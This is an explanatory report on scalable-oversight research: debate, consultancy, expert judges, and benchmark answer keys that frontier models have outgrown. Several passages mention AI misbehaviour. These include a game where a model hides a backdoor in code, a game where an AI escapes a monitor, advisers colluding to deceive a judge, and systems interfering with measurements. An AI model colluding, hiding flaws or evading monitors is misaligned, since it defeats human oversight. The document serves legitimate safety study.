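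In the successful pairings, when the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first message, its verdicts matched those after a full debate at least 94% of the time. Adding a second adviser who defended their own solution did not reliably help in the code experiments, so the critic's benefit did not come just from giving the judge more to read. The researchers did not test whether later replies would be more useful in training.

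Using an answer key in place of experts also assumes that the key is right. In earlier experiments with a different collection of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges approved far more failing programs after a debate. They traced this to errors in the tasks and tests. One task was to produce a series covering every day from one date through another. From 1 through 10 January is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's approval was counted as a mistake.

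### Replacing the weak judge with a stronger one

To find out what a better judge would add, Elasky and colleagues took the finished code debates from the first pairing and gave them to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The solutions and arguments stayed exactly the same. These are the macro-F1 scores with the original instructions:

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
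|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The solution and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The solution and the critic's first message | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler instructions, the stronger judge gained only 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. In one sense, then, an able judge makes debate nearly pointless. The stronger judge could already tell most of the right solutions from the wrong ones, as we would expect if the objection to expert judges were right.

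The table also shows that the weaker judge did better with one message from a critic than the stronger judge did without one. When both had a critic, the two judges did almost equally well. The critic's own verdicts imply a macro-F1 of about 0.86, and both judges scored close to that with its help. Improving their verdicts much further would have required a better critic.

If a layperson can already check the critic's claims, an expert may judge little better than they do after a debate, even if the expert would have judged much better without one. If the layperson can't check the claims, as with someone who has never seen a computer program, an expert may make the difference between success and failure. The experiment only covers the first case, because Qwen3.5-35B was already a competent programmer.

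The result also doesn't show what would happen if the debaters then became more capable than the stronger judge. Qwen3.5-122B gained little from debate because the debaters were only as capable as it was. If the conditions proposed by Elasky and colleagues are right, a much better critic would make debate useful to that judge again, as long as the judge could still check the criticisms. The same would apply to an expert judge.

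### Advisers who try to agree

In debate, the judge chooses between two advisers who never agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the advisers change their answers. Two strong models start with different answers. In each of up to five rounds, they look for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

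The questions were multiple-choice ones from three expert-level collections covering many academic subjects. The researchers kept only questions on which the two advisers disagreed and one of them was right, 620 in all. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Here is how often they were right on average:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering alone | 19.6% |
| Reading two separate arguments | 57.0% |
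| Debate | 49.2% |
| Trying to agree | 62.1% |

The large improvement over answering alone is partly an effect of the design, because a judge that knows one of two advisers is right can expect to score 50% by guessing. On average, these small judges did no better than that with debate. They did better with the cooperative format than with debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question collection.

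Whether cooperation or debate helped more depended on the judge's ability. For one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers also used GPT-4 as a stronger judge, and they ranked the three judges by how well each answered alone. Cooperation helped the weakest judges by an average of 6.3 percentage points more than debate did, but it helped the middle and strongest judges by 3.7 and 2.8 points less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching advisers attack one another's arguments, whereas weaker ones need the advisers to settle the question themselves.

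The judges contributed very little to the successful cases. The advisers agreed at least 96% of the time, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 out of 607 cases. A judge that automatically accepted every agreed answer would have done almost as well. Always believing the better adviser would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly higher than the cooperative method, although a real judge might not know which adviser was better.

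If the judge accepts what the advisers agree on, the safety of the method depends on the advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Even so, the advisers sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. On the hardest collection, the judges were correct about 57% of the time when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 argued separately, but only 38% of the time when the two models tried to agree.

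This makes the method a poor answer to the objection about expert judges. It removes the need for an able judge by trusting the advisers, but scalable oversight is mainly for systems that people don't yet have good reason to trust. Two dishonest advisers could agree on a lie, and a judge who accepts every agreement would miss it. Still, the results are a reason to match the format to the judge, since an expert may benefit from an argument that would only confuse a beginner.

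### Non-programmers and unconvincing liars

Researchers at New York University tried to create a larger gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the right output. AI models argued for the outputs in debates and consultancies, and the judges could also use a search engine.

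This design tests a gap in skill more directly than the story trials did, because the judge can see the whole program but doesn't know how to read it. The researchers reasoned, much as Michael does, that success would suggest experts could supervise superhuman AI systems.

The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated fairly easy questions. The model couldn't argue competently for wrong answers, so judges did well even with a single adviser. The second pilot used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus. That model refused to help if the instructions sounded like a request to deceive, so the researchers had to remove any mention of lying.

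The researchers also gave the models a record of what the program did at each step. The model defending the wrong answer got a doctored record that supported its case. This improved the lies only slightly. On the harder questions, the models made obvious mistakes whichever answer they defended, and the researchers dropped the project in that form.

High scores in the consultancies made the experiment useless as a test of debate. The researchers wanted to imitate an adviser who knows much more than the judge and can exploit that advantage. If a wrong adviser can't fool the judge even without debate, the experiment can't show whether debate protects the judge. The researchers therefore didn't count the pilots as evidence against debate.

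The same difficulty applies to tests with experts. To learn whether debate protects a physicist, an experimenter has to find questions on which a model can mislead the physicist. The first two models tried here couldn't even mislead non-programmers reliably. Later models are much better at code, so a new attempt might create the intended gap. It would still need a model that will argue for a wrong answer as well as it argues for a right one.

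### What a better judge buys

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the ability of both sides. They used Elo ratings, a system originally for chess players. If the overseer has a rating of G and the opponent has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

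An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer who is 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model gets a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It also gets a rating for each role it plays in a game. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponents. The researchers plot the game ratings against the general ones and expect a flat stretch for models too weak to play, a rising line as ability starts to matter, and another flat stretch once extra ability no longer helps.

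The other games were Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy; Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a harmful flaw in a program and another inspects it; and Wargames, in which an AI system tries to escape from a monitor in an imaginary story. The researchers also studied chains of oversight, in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, and every step must succeed for the chain to succeed.

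For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, they estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The estimates fall as the gap grows. Debate's higher figure is less impressive because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play hardly ever wins the other games.

We can also use the fitted lines to calculate how much a better judge would extend oversight. Suppose each extra point of general rating adds *a* points to the judge's rating in the game and *b* points to the opponent's. If the judge's general rating rises by 200, its rating in the game rises by 200*a*. The opponent's general rating must then rise by 200*a*/*b* to keep the judge's chance of winning the same. So each point added to the judge's general rating raises the limit of oversight by *a*/*b* points.

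The slopes in these examples are invented. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, a judge who improves by 200 points can handle an opponent who is only 100 points better than before. If both slopes are 1, the judge can handle an improvement of 200 points, and if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, an improvement of 400. In all three cases, a judge who stops improving will eventually meet an opponent who is too strong, which is the objection's third step.

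Backdoor Code was closest to the first case. Stronger models gained a lot when they attacked and very little when they inspected, so a better inspector would extend the limit only slightly. (The stronger attackers succeeded more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended. Their flaws were no harder to spot.)

In Debate, however, the judges' line rose while the debaters' line was nearly flat, so *b* was close to zero and *a*/*b* was very large. Taken literally, this means a judge good enough for today's debaters will also be good enough for much stronger ones. Choosing an expert would then do more than postpone the problem, because the extra ability would help against debaters of almost any strength.

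Relying on that conclusion would be unwise. The line comes from questions testing whether models repeat common falsehoods. Two other collections gave similar results, but on a third the judges' line was also mostly flat, so a better judge gained little. The debaters were also told to argue but not trained to win, and debaters who learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses could have a steeper line. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, though they note that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

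The calculation also cannot be used to estimate the effect of replacing a lay judge with an expert, because Chatbot Arena ratings combine knowledge, reasoning and a pleasant writing style in a single number. A physicist and a historian might reason equally well, but the physicist would be a far better judge of a debate about physics and might be no better at judging one about wills.

### How far model judges resemble people

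Some experiments have given the same task to both kinds of judge. In the hidden-story experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people and model judges scored as follows:

| | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both model and human judges by 28 percentage points over answering alone. But it beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, by 22 points with model judges and only 10 with human judges, because the humans gained much more from consultancy. Experiments with model judges could therefore overstate how much debate improves on the ordinary practice of listening to one AI system.

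Using weaker models as judges could also underestimate how well debate works. Carro and colleagues found that people correct their judgements through debate while weaker models do not. The judge that invented a special rule for n = 0 made a mistake that seems unlikely in a careful human programmer, who could also run the program. If model judges fail because they can't read carefully or keep track of an argument, we learn little from their failures about a specialist who can do both but lacks some new concept.

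Model judges may also share weaknesses with the debaters. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than expected from its general ability, and wondered whether the judges preferred the style of their own family. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and the critic came from the same developer. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge, and the team agreed to try critics from other families. A human expert would probably have different blind spots from both models, which could be a reason to include an expert even if a model judge were just as accurate on average.

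An expert's handicap may also differ from a small model's. A small model usually knows less than a large one and reasons less well, so we can't tell from its failures which gap matters more. An expert judging a superhuman system might be far behind in only one of the two. Kenton and colleagues consider it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and judge the arguments of superhuman AI. Their study used no human judges, and none of its models was superhuman at most tasks.

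## Expert answer keys that models have overtaken

Most of the experiments with model judges did not need experts present, because the researchers could score verdicts against existing answer keys. But specialists wrote many of those keys, and a key is a good standard only while the people who wrote it know the subject better than the model. For some of the best-known question sets, the specialists no longer know the subject better than the models do.

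### Science questions that outsiders cannot look up

In the story trials, judges needed the debaters only because the experimenters had hidden the story. Bowman explains in his *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* slides that debate researchers wanted a harder test, on which smart, careful judges with plenty of resources would still need the debaters. David Rein and colleagues at New York University released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in 2023.

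People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same subfield then tried them, to confirm that someone besides the writer could find the answer. People from other sciences also tried them, with full web access, to confirm that clever outsiders would struggle. Many of the questions require practical know-how that specialists rarely write down, so a search engine is of limited use.

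The outsiders got 34% of the 448 questions right after spending an average of more than half an hour on each, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing among the four options would have given them about 25%. The experts got 65%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts the experts' score at 74% after discounting the mistakes they identified. In about a quarter of the answers, then, a qualified specialist disagreed with the key and did not admit a mistake. Some of those questions may be flawed, but we can't tell how many from the percentages.

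GPT-4 with a search engine scored 39% on GPQA in 2023, barely higher than the non-experts. It could add little to what a judge already knew, and Bowman concluded that full tests with AI debaters on GPQA would have to wait for better models. Within about a year, frontier models were outscoring the experts.

Developers now usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists a score of 94.3% for the company's own model and at least 89.9% for every other model in its table. The software company Vellum puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.0%, or 190 of the 198 questions. The experts' 65% comes from the full set. A new group of experts would probably do better on Diamond, since it leaves out the questions the first experts failed, but they would have to score far above 65%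 to match these models.

GPQA was suitable for sandwiching for perhaps a year, while models were ahead of non-experts but still behind experts. A layperson overseeing GPT-6 Astra on the Diamond questions today would get 190 of the 198 right by accepting every answer. A method that helped her catch half of the remaining mistakes would raise her score by only four questions, which could easily be luck. Someone would also have to check whether the model or the key was wrong in each of the eight disagreements.

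GPQA is still somewhat useful for testing debate. An experimenter can tell one debater to defend a wrong answer, however capable the debater is, as long as the answer key is right and the judge doesn't know the answer. Researchers can also keep using older models. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues studied advisers who try to agree, using GPQA questions on which two fairly old models disagreed. But choosing questions this way removes the main difficulty of supervising a model that is right 96% of the time, which is that people stop looking for its mistakes.

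Harder questions from experts postpone the problem only briefly. Jiang and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, because frontier models got only about 20% to 40% of them right. In February 2026, the best score with tools in Google DeepMind's table was 53.1%. By September, Vellum reported 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate in months.

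### Doctors who could no longer improve the answer

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a patient's question usually has no single right answer, so for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote criteria for judging answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic medical conversations, with a total of 48,000 criteria. A criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. The model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

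OpenAI then compared the models with doctors. Some doctors wrote answers alone, and others tried to improve the models' answers. The doctors who worked alone scored lowest. Doctors' edits raised the scores of answers from the September 2024 models, but no longer helped when OpenAI repeated the exercise with its April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

In seven months, doctors went from improving the models' answers to making no measurable improvement by doctors' own criteria. This doesn't mean that the models had become better doctors. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, and a long, thorough reply can meet many criteria that a busy doctor's reply would miss. GPT-4.1 was also grading its own answers. Most of the conversations are synthetic, as *Dissecting HealthBench* points out, so they may lack the changes of subject and unexpected worries of real patients.

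Doctors had more help on a newer test, HealthBench Professional, released in 2026. With unlimited time and web access, they scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version built for clinicians. About a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, so the choice of questions probably didn't favour the models. But OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own products. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the doctors, at 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored below them, at 36.1.

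A model outperformed doctors by a standard that other doctors had set. This is possible because listing what a good answer should contain is easier than writing one that contains it all, just as readers can notice what is missing from an essay they couldn't have written. Experts may therefore still be useful judges of models that write better answers than they do.

However, the criteria cover only what the doctors thought to include. Suppose a model notices a rare interaction between two drugs that none of the doctors considered. The model gets no credit if no criterion mentions the interaction, and if a criterion recommends one of the drugs, the model loses points for correctly advising against it.

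### A panel can outlast its members

One way to keep experts ahead of the model is to combine their answers. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a set of questions about chemical explanations, eight chemists checked the answer key by answering 600 questions without seeing the source papers. On average, each chemist was right 73.3% of the time, but at least five of the eight chose the key's answer on 94% of the questions.

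If each chemist had independently had a 73.3% chance of answering each question correctly, at least five would have been right only about 86% of the time. The panel did better because its members tended to miss different questions. One chemist was right 94.1% of the time within his own specialty. When two or three chemists got a question wrong, they usually chose different wrong answers, which also suggests that the key was sound. If another option had been equally good, we would expect them to agree on it.

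GPT-5.4 answered 76.7% of the same questions correctly, beating the average chemist. But of its 140 mistakes, 125 were on questions that at least five chemists had answered correctly. An experimenter could therefore still run a sandwiching experiment with this model by using the panel as the standard, but not by relying on a single chemist. A panel can't help with a mistake that the whole field makes, and a model that keeps improving will eventually overtake panels too. This is the objection's third step, applied to the source of the answers instead of the judge.

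### When the model is right and the key is wrong

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written by expert mathematicians and vetted by others. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. In June 2026, its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals among the previous version's 350 problems.

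The first signs of errors in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* came from an AI-assisted review. In May, Epoch posted a notice saying that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and said a thorough human review would follow.

This is rather good news for scalable oversight, because AI systems flagged possible mistakes that the experts had overlooked, and people then checked them. But this kind of review will tend to miss problems where the AI makes the same mistake as the author.

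According to Epoch's posts on Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The faulty key had therefore done limited harm to comparisons between models. It would do more harm in an experiment on oversight, and that harm grows as the model improves.

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5 out of 100 questions. Assume the model is as likely to be right on those questions as on any others, and never makes the same mistake as the key.

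| Questions the model really gets right | Its score by the key | Share of answers marked wrong that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

An experimenter testing the weakest model can ignore the questions with wrong answer keys, because nearly every answer marked wrong really is wrong. But most of the strongest model's apparent mistakes are errors in the key, so an experiment meant to test whether a judge can catch that model's mistakes will mostly test whether the judge can be persuaded to reject correct answers.

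Debate makes the confusion worse because the experimenter uses the key to decide which debater is honest. If the key is wrong, the supposed liar may be defending the truth, and when the judge sides with that debater, the experimenter counts a failure. The better debate works, the more often this will happen. Elasky and colleagues found a small case of this in the programming task whose test had miscounted the days in a range of dates. Training a model on such a key would teach it to repeat the experts' mistakes.

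Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam collection used in the first sandwiching test, have errors in their answers, so an error rate of 5% is not pessimistic.

### Answers that a program can check

Some questions can be graded without an expert who already knows the answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests giving models problems that people have tried and failed to solve, if a program can check the solutions. It also recommends optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster. Anyone can time two programs to see which is faster without knowing the fastest possible version.

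*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) applies this idea to 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Epoch AI now counts 17 of the 68 as solved, including those that people or other AI systems solved outside the test.

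Researchers could use problems whose proofs Lean can check to test debate beyond the reach of experts, even though nobody needs a debate to supervise a model on those problems. Two debaters could argue in ordinary language about whether a proof of an Erdős problem is correct, with a mathematician who has not seen Lean's verdict as the judge. The researchers would know who was right even if no mathematician did, so the evidence claim would not apply to this test.

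A program can only check what someone has specified. A mathematician still has to make sure that the statement in Lean means what Erdős meant. A program could check the algebra in Hsu's physics paper, but that wouldn't reveal the error Oppenheim alleged, which was that the equations tested the wrong property.

Checking only the final answer is an even weaker test of whether a judge should trust a model's reasoning. Most FrontierMath problems ask for a number or formula, which a program compares with the author's. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone that models solved validly, but with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. A program would give these solutions full credit, as it would a lucky guess.

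### Answers that only the writer knows, or nobody knows yet

A question writer may know the answer because of their position, not because they are cleverer than everyone else. For example, someone who has written an unpublished story knows how it ends. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten research-level questions and kept the answers encrypted until February 13, so only they could consult the answers before then.

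Questions with expert-written answers can reach the edge of research but not much further, because the expert must already have found the answer. The expert's proof may also not be enough to grade a different proof of the same result. Lauren Williams, whose group formally graded AI systems' answers to research questions, told Harvard FAS that a few of the correct proofs were new and very different from the human authors' own. Someone had to read those proofs to decide whether they were correct.

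For other questions, the answer can eventually be observed. Perhaps no chemist can tell which of two candidate drugs for a new disease is better, but a clinical trial can show it. An experimenter could hold debates about the two drugs before the trial and score the judge against the result. The same method would work for next year's inflation or the strength of a new alloy.

One drawback of waiting for outcomes is that they may arrive after the models being tested have stopped being useful. Outcomes also depend partly on chance. If a judge gives one drug a 70% chance of doing better and it does worse, the judge may still have been right about the odds, and it would take many such cases to find out. An outcome is also weak evidence about the judge's reasoning, because a drug may work for a different reason from the one that persuaded the judge. Finally, Cotra warned that a sufficiently capable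 system might interfere with the measurements.

### Marking the exact mistake

All these keys share a weakness when they show only which answer is right. A judge who rejects a bad proof for a bad reason is still scored as fully correct. Training debaters on that verdict rewards whichever one supplied the bad reason.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents collections of worked solutions in which experts marked the mistakes. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban. One collection adds step-by-step correct solutions and expert-written flawed ones to GPQA Diamond. A judge first says whether a solution is flawed and then must identify the flaw.

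Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Here is how often the best model and the human experts found the mistake that the annotators had marked:

| Type of solution | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |
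| Answers about Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Answers about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |

The medical figure for experts comes from one clinician, although several contributed to the annotations. The surgery figure comes from a vote among three experts. This again suggests that a group of experts is a better standard than one expert, but the two sets of questions also differ.

The third row is the most worrying for oversight. Both people and models often missed a faulty step when the conclusion was right. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed about these arguments, so the marks may be unreliable too. For the GPQA solutions, they gave o3 both the correct and flawed versions and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the author's only 78.5% of the time. It can be unclear where an argument first goes wrong, even with the correct solution available. Another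 model judged whether the descriptions matched, and it may have made mistakes too.

Experts can plant errors in a correct solution and know where they are, even if they couldn't have found them unaided. A mathematician who changes a sign on the fortieth page of a correct proof knows exactly where the flaw is, even if it would take her a month to find the same flaw in a colleague's work. Planted errors can therefore test judges who are as expert as the person who planted them. But this method requires a correct solution to start from, and a person may not think of the mistakes that a deceptive model would choose. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may differ from those that models would make if they were trained to debate.

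### Questions that are left without a key

None of these substitutes works for a question that has no precise statement, no early outcome and no correct solution to start from. Examples include whether Hsu's paper uses the right notion of locality, whether a plan for regulating a new technology will work over fifty years, whether a line of research is worth a decade of effort, and most moral questions.

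Such questions are a large part of what people hope scalable oversight will help with. The questions experimenters can test it on may well be easier to debate, since debaters can often make a claim precise for a judge when a program or a clinical trial can check it. High scores on them would be encouraging, but we couldn't assume the same judges would do as well on the rest.

For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI proposes using the ways people already judge one another's work. For example, a model could enter a paper for a conference prize or submit an article to a law review. Experts would then have to read the work and judge its quality, rather than supply an answer in advance.

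## Experts as judges of code, research and mathematical proofs

Companies that train language models already use experts to judge answers that have no answer key. OpenAI, for instance, paid programmers to rate ChatGPT's code and trained the model on their ratings. The objection is about judges like these, whose ratings determine what a model learns. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested whether a second model could help such judges.

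The second model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to point out mistakes in answers. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. The path "/safedir2/passwords", for example, would pass the check. An experienced programmer might overlook this flaw, but a beginner can confirm it once someone has pointed it out.

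### Programmers with and without a critic

The reviewers came from the same group of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

To measure what the reviewers missed, McAleese and colleagues needed code with known bugs. For one set of tasks, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The other set used mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and that a rater had already caught. The inserted bugs were more serious on average and harder for people to find, but less typical of the mistakes models make.

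Contractors then compared four reviews of the same code at a time, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They could see a description of the known bug, so they only had to check whether each review mentioned it. Contractors agreed with one another more when they had a known bug to look for. CriticGPT learned from such ratings, so if the raters had rewarded any criticism that sounded serious, it might have learned to invent convincing bugs.

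The models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the contractors had tried to choose bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. Raters preferred the models' reviews of this code more than 80% of the time. On the naturally occurring mistakes, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the reviewers' poor results. The most important was that people working alone made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. A better-qualified reviewer would therefore have done better on some tasks, and the researchers are sure that some people could have beaten the models. But more expertise wouldn't necessarily have led reviewers to make more comments.

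When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote much more thorough reviews than they did alone. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. These reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented problems and trivial complaints, though reviewers working alone invented the fewest problems.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critic that makes more comments will usually catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, they produced 28 candidate reviews and chose the one with the highest value of

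predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

The predicted rating came from a model trained on the contractors' judgements. A larger bonus favoured longer reviews, which caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. A model can learn to write bad code from missed bugs, while false alarms take up reviewers' time and can lead them to reject good code.

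Reviewers working with CriticGPT struck a better balance between finding bugs and avoiding false claims than the model could alone at any setting of the bonus. So the experts still contributed something, mostly by rejecting false claims. A judge in a debate does the same work, which is easier than finding the bugs.

The researchers also gave CriticGPT answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", mostly for tasks that didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside its criticism, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it flagged a problem.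 Still, some of the ratings used to train ChatGPT were wrong, and the people who gave them could see the mistake when it was pointed out.

The experts were therefore weaker than the critic at finding bugs, at least on these tasks. The study doesn't show that they were weaker programmers than ChatGPT, whose answers were usually short and contained many mistakes. McAleese and colleagues didn't test bugs spread across many parts of a large program, which are harder to explain in a single comment. Models now write much longer programs, so those bugs matter more than they did in 2024.

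### Researchers who judged an AI system's attempt at their own question

A scientific paper can contain no false statement and still be bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could produce good research. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that research teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent's attempts had unusually well-qualified judges, because members of the team that had written each paper reviewed the attempt at its question.

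One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, and access to the web. The teams had worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

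The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the ones the teams had started with. But the reviewers gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. The reviewers were confident in both verdicts.

Both reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments. The personas agent studied only a few, seemingly hand-picked character traits. The other agent tried several ways of using the model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow, although the agents had already revised their papers once for readability.

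The experts here were clearly the stronger party. They had spent months on the same question and already had an answer, so they closely resembled the judge in the objection's second premise, who can nearly check the answer directly. But no one would have that advantage when judging research on a question that people had failed to answer.

Kirgis and colleagues write that they studied only two papers because reviews like these take days of work by experts on the exact question. Ordinary peer review takes less time but is much less reliable. They cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Expertise in machine learning evidently doesn't make a judge reliable when the judge has only a few hours.

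AI reviewers might have saved the experts some of this work. The agents sent their drafts to several, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts made later, including complaints about hand-picked traits and a sweeping conclusion drawn from six failed attempts. But it listed these serious faults among many minor ones, and it mostly recommended a weak rejection where the experts saw no case for acceptance. Another AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts.

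A human judge with these AI reviews might have found the faults faster, but would still have had to recognise which ones ruined the paper. That judgment seems to have been the experts' main advantage, and it's hard to see how to reduce it to a small check, as one can with a bug in a program.

The experiment has limits as a test of judges. Both reviewers knew that an AI system had written the paper, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers were also bad, so we can't tell whether the experts would have recognised an excellent paper that took an unfamiliar approach. We can't tell whether the AI reviewer would have either, since it might have rejected any paper.

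### The 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research-level mathematics questions whose authors had kept the answers encrypted. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, expert feedback suggested that at least five of OpenAI's attempts were probably right. OpenAI had been confident in another attempt that turned out to be wrong.

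On 6 October, OpenAI gave experts many more proofs to check, with no known answers to check them against. It published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when International Business Times Australia published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

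About 42% of the main results came with a machine-checkable proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. A company representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. That is lower than the 58% without a Lean proof, perhaps because the two figures count different things.

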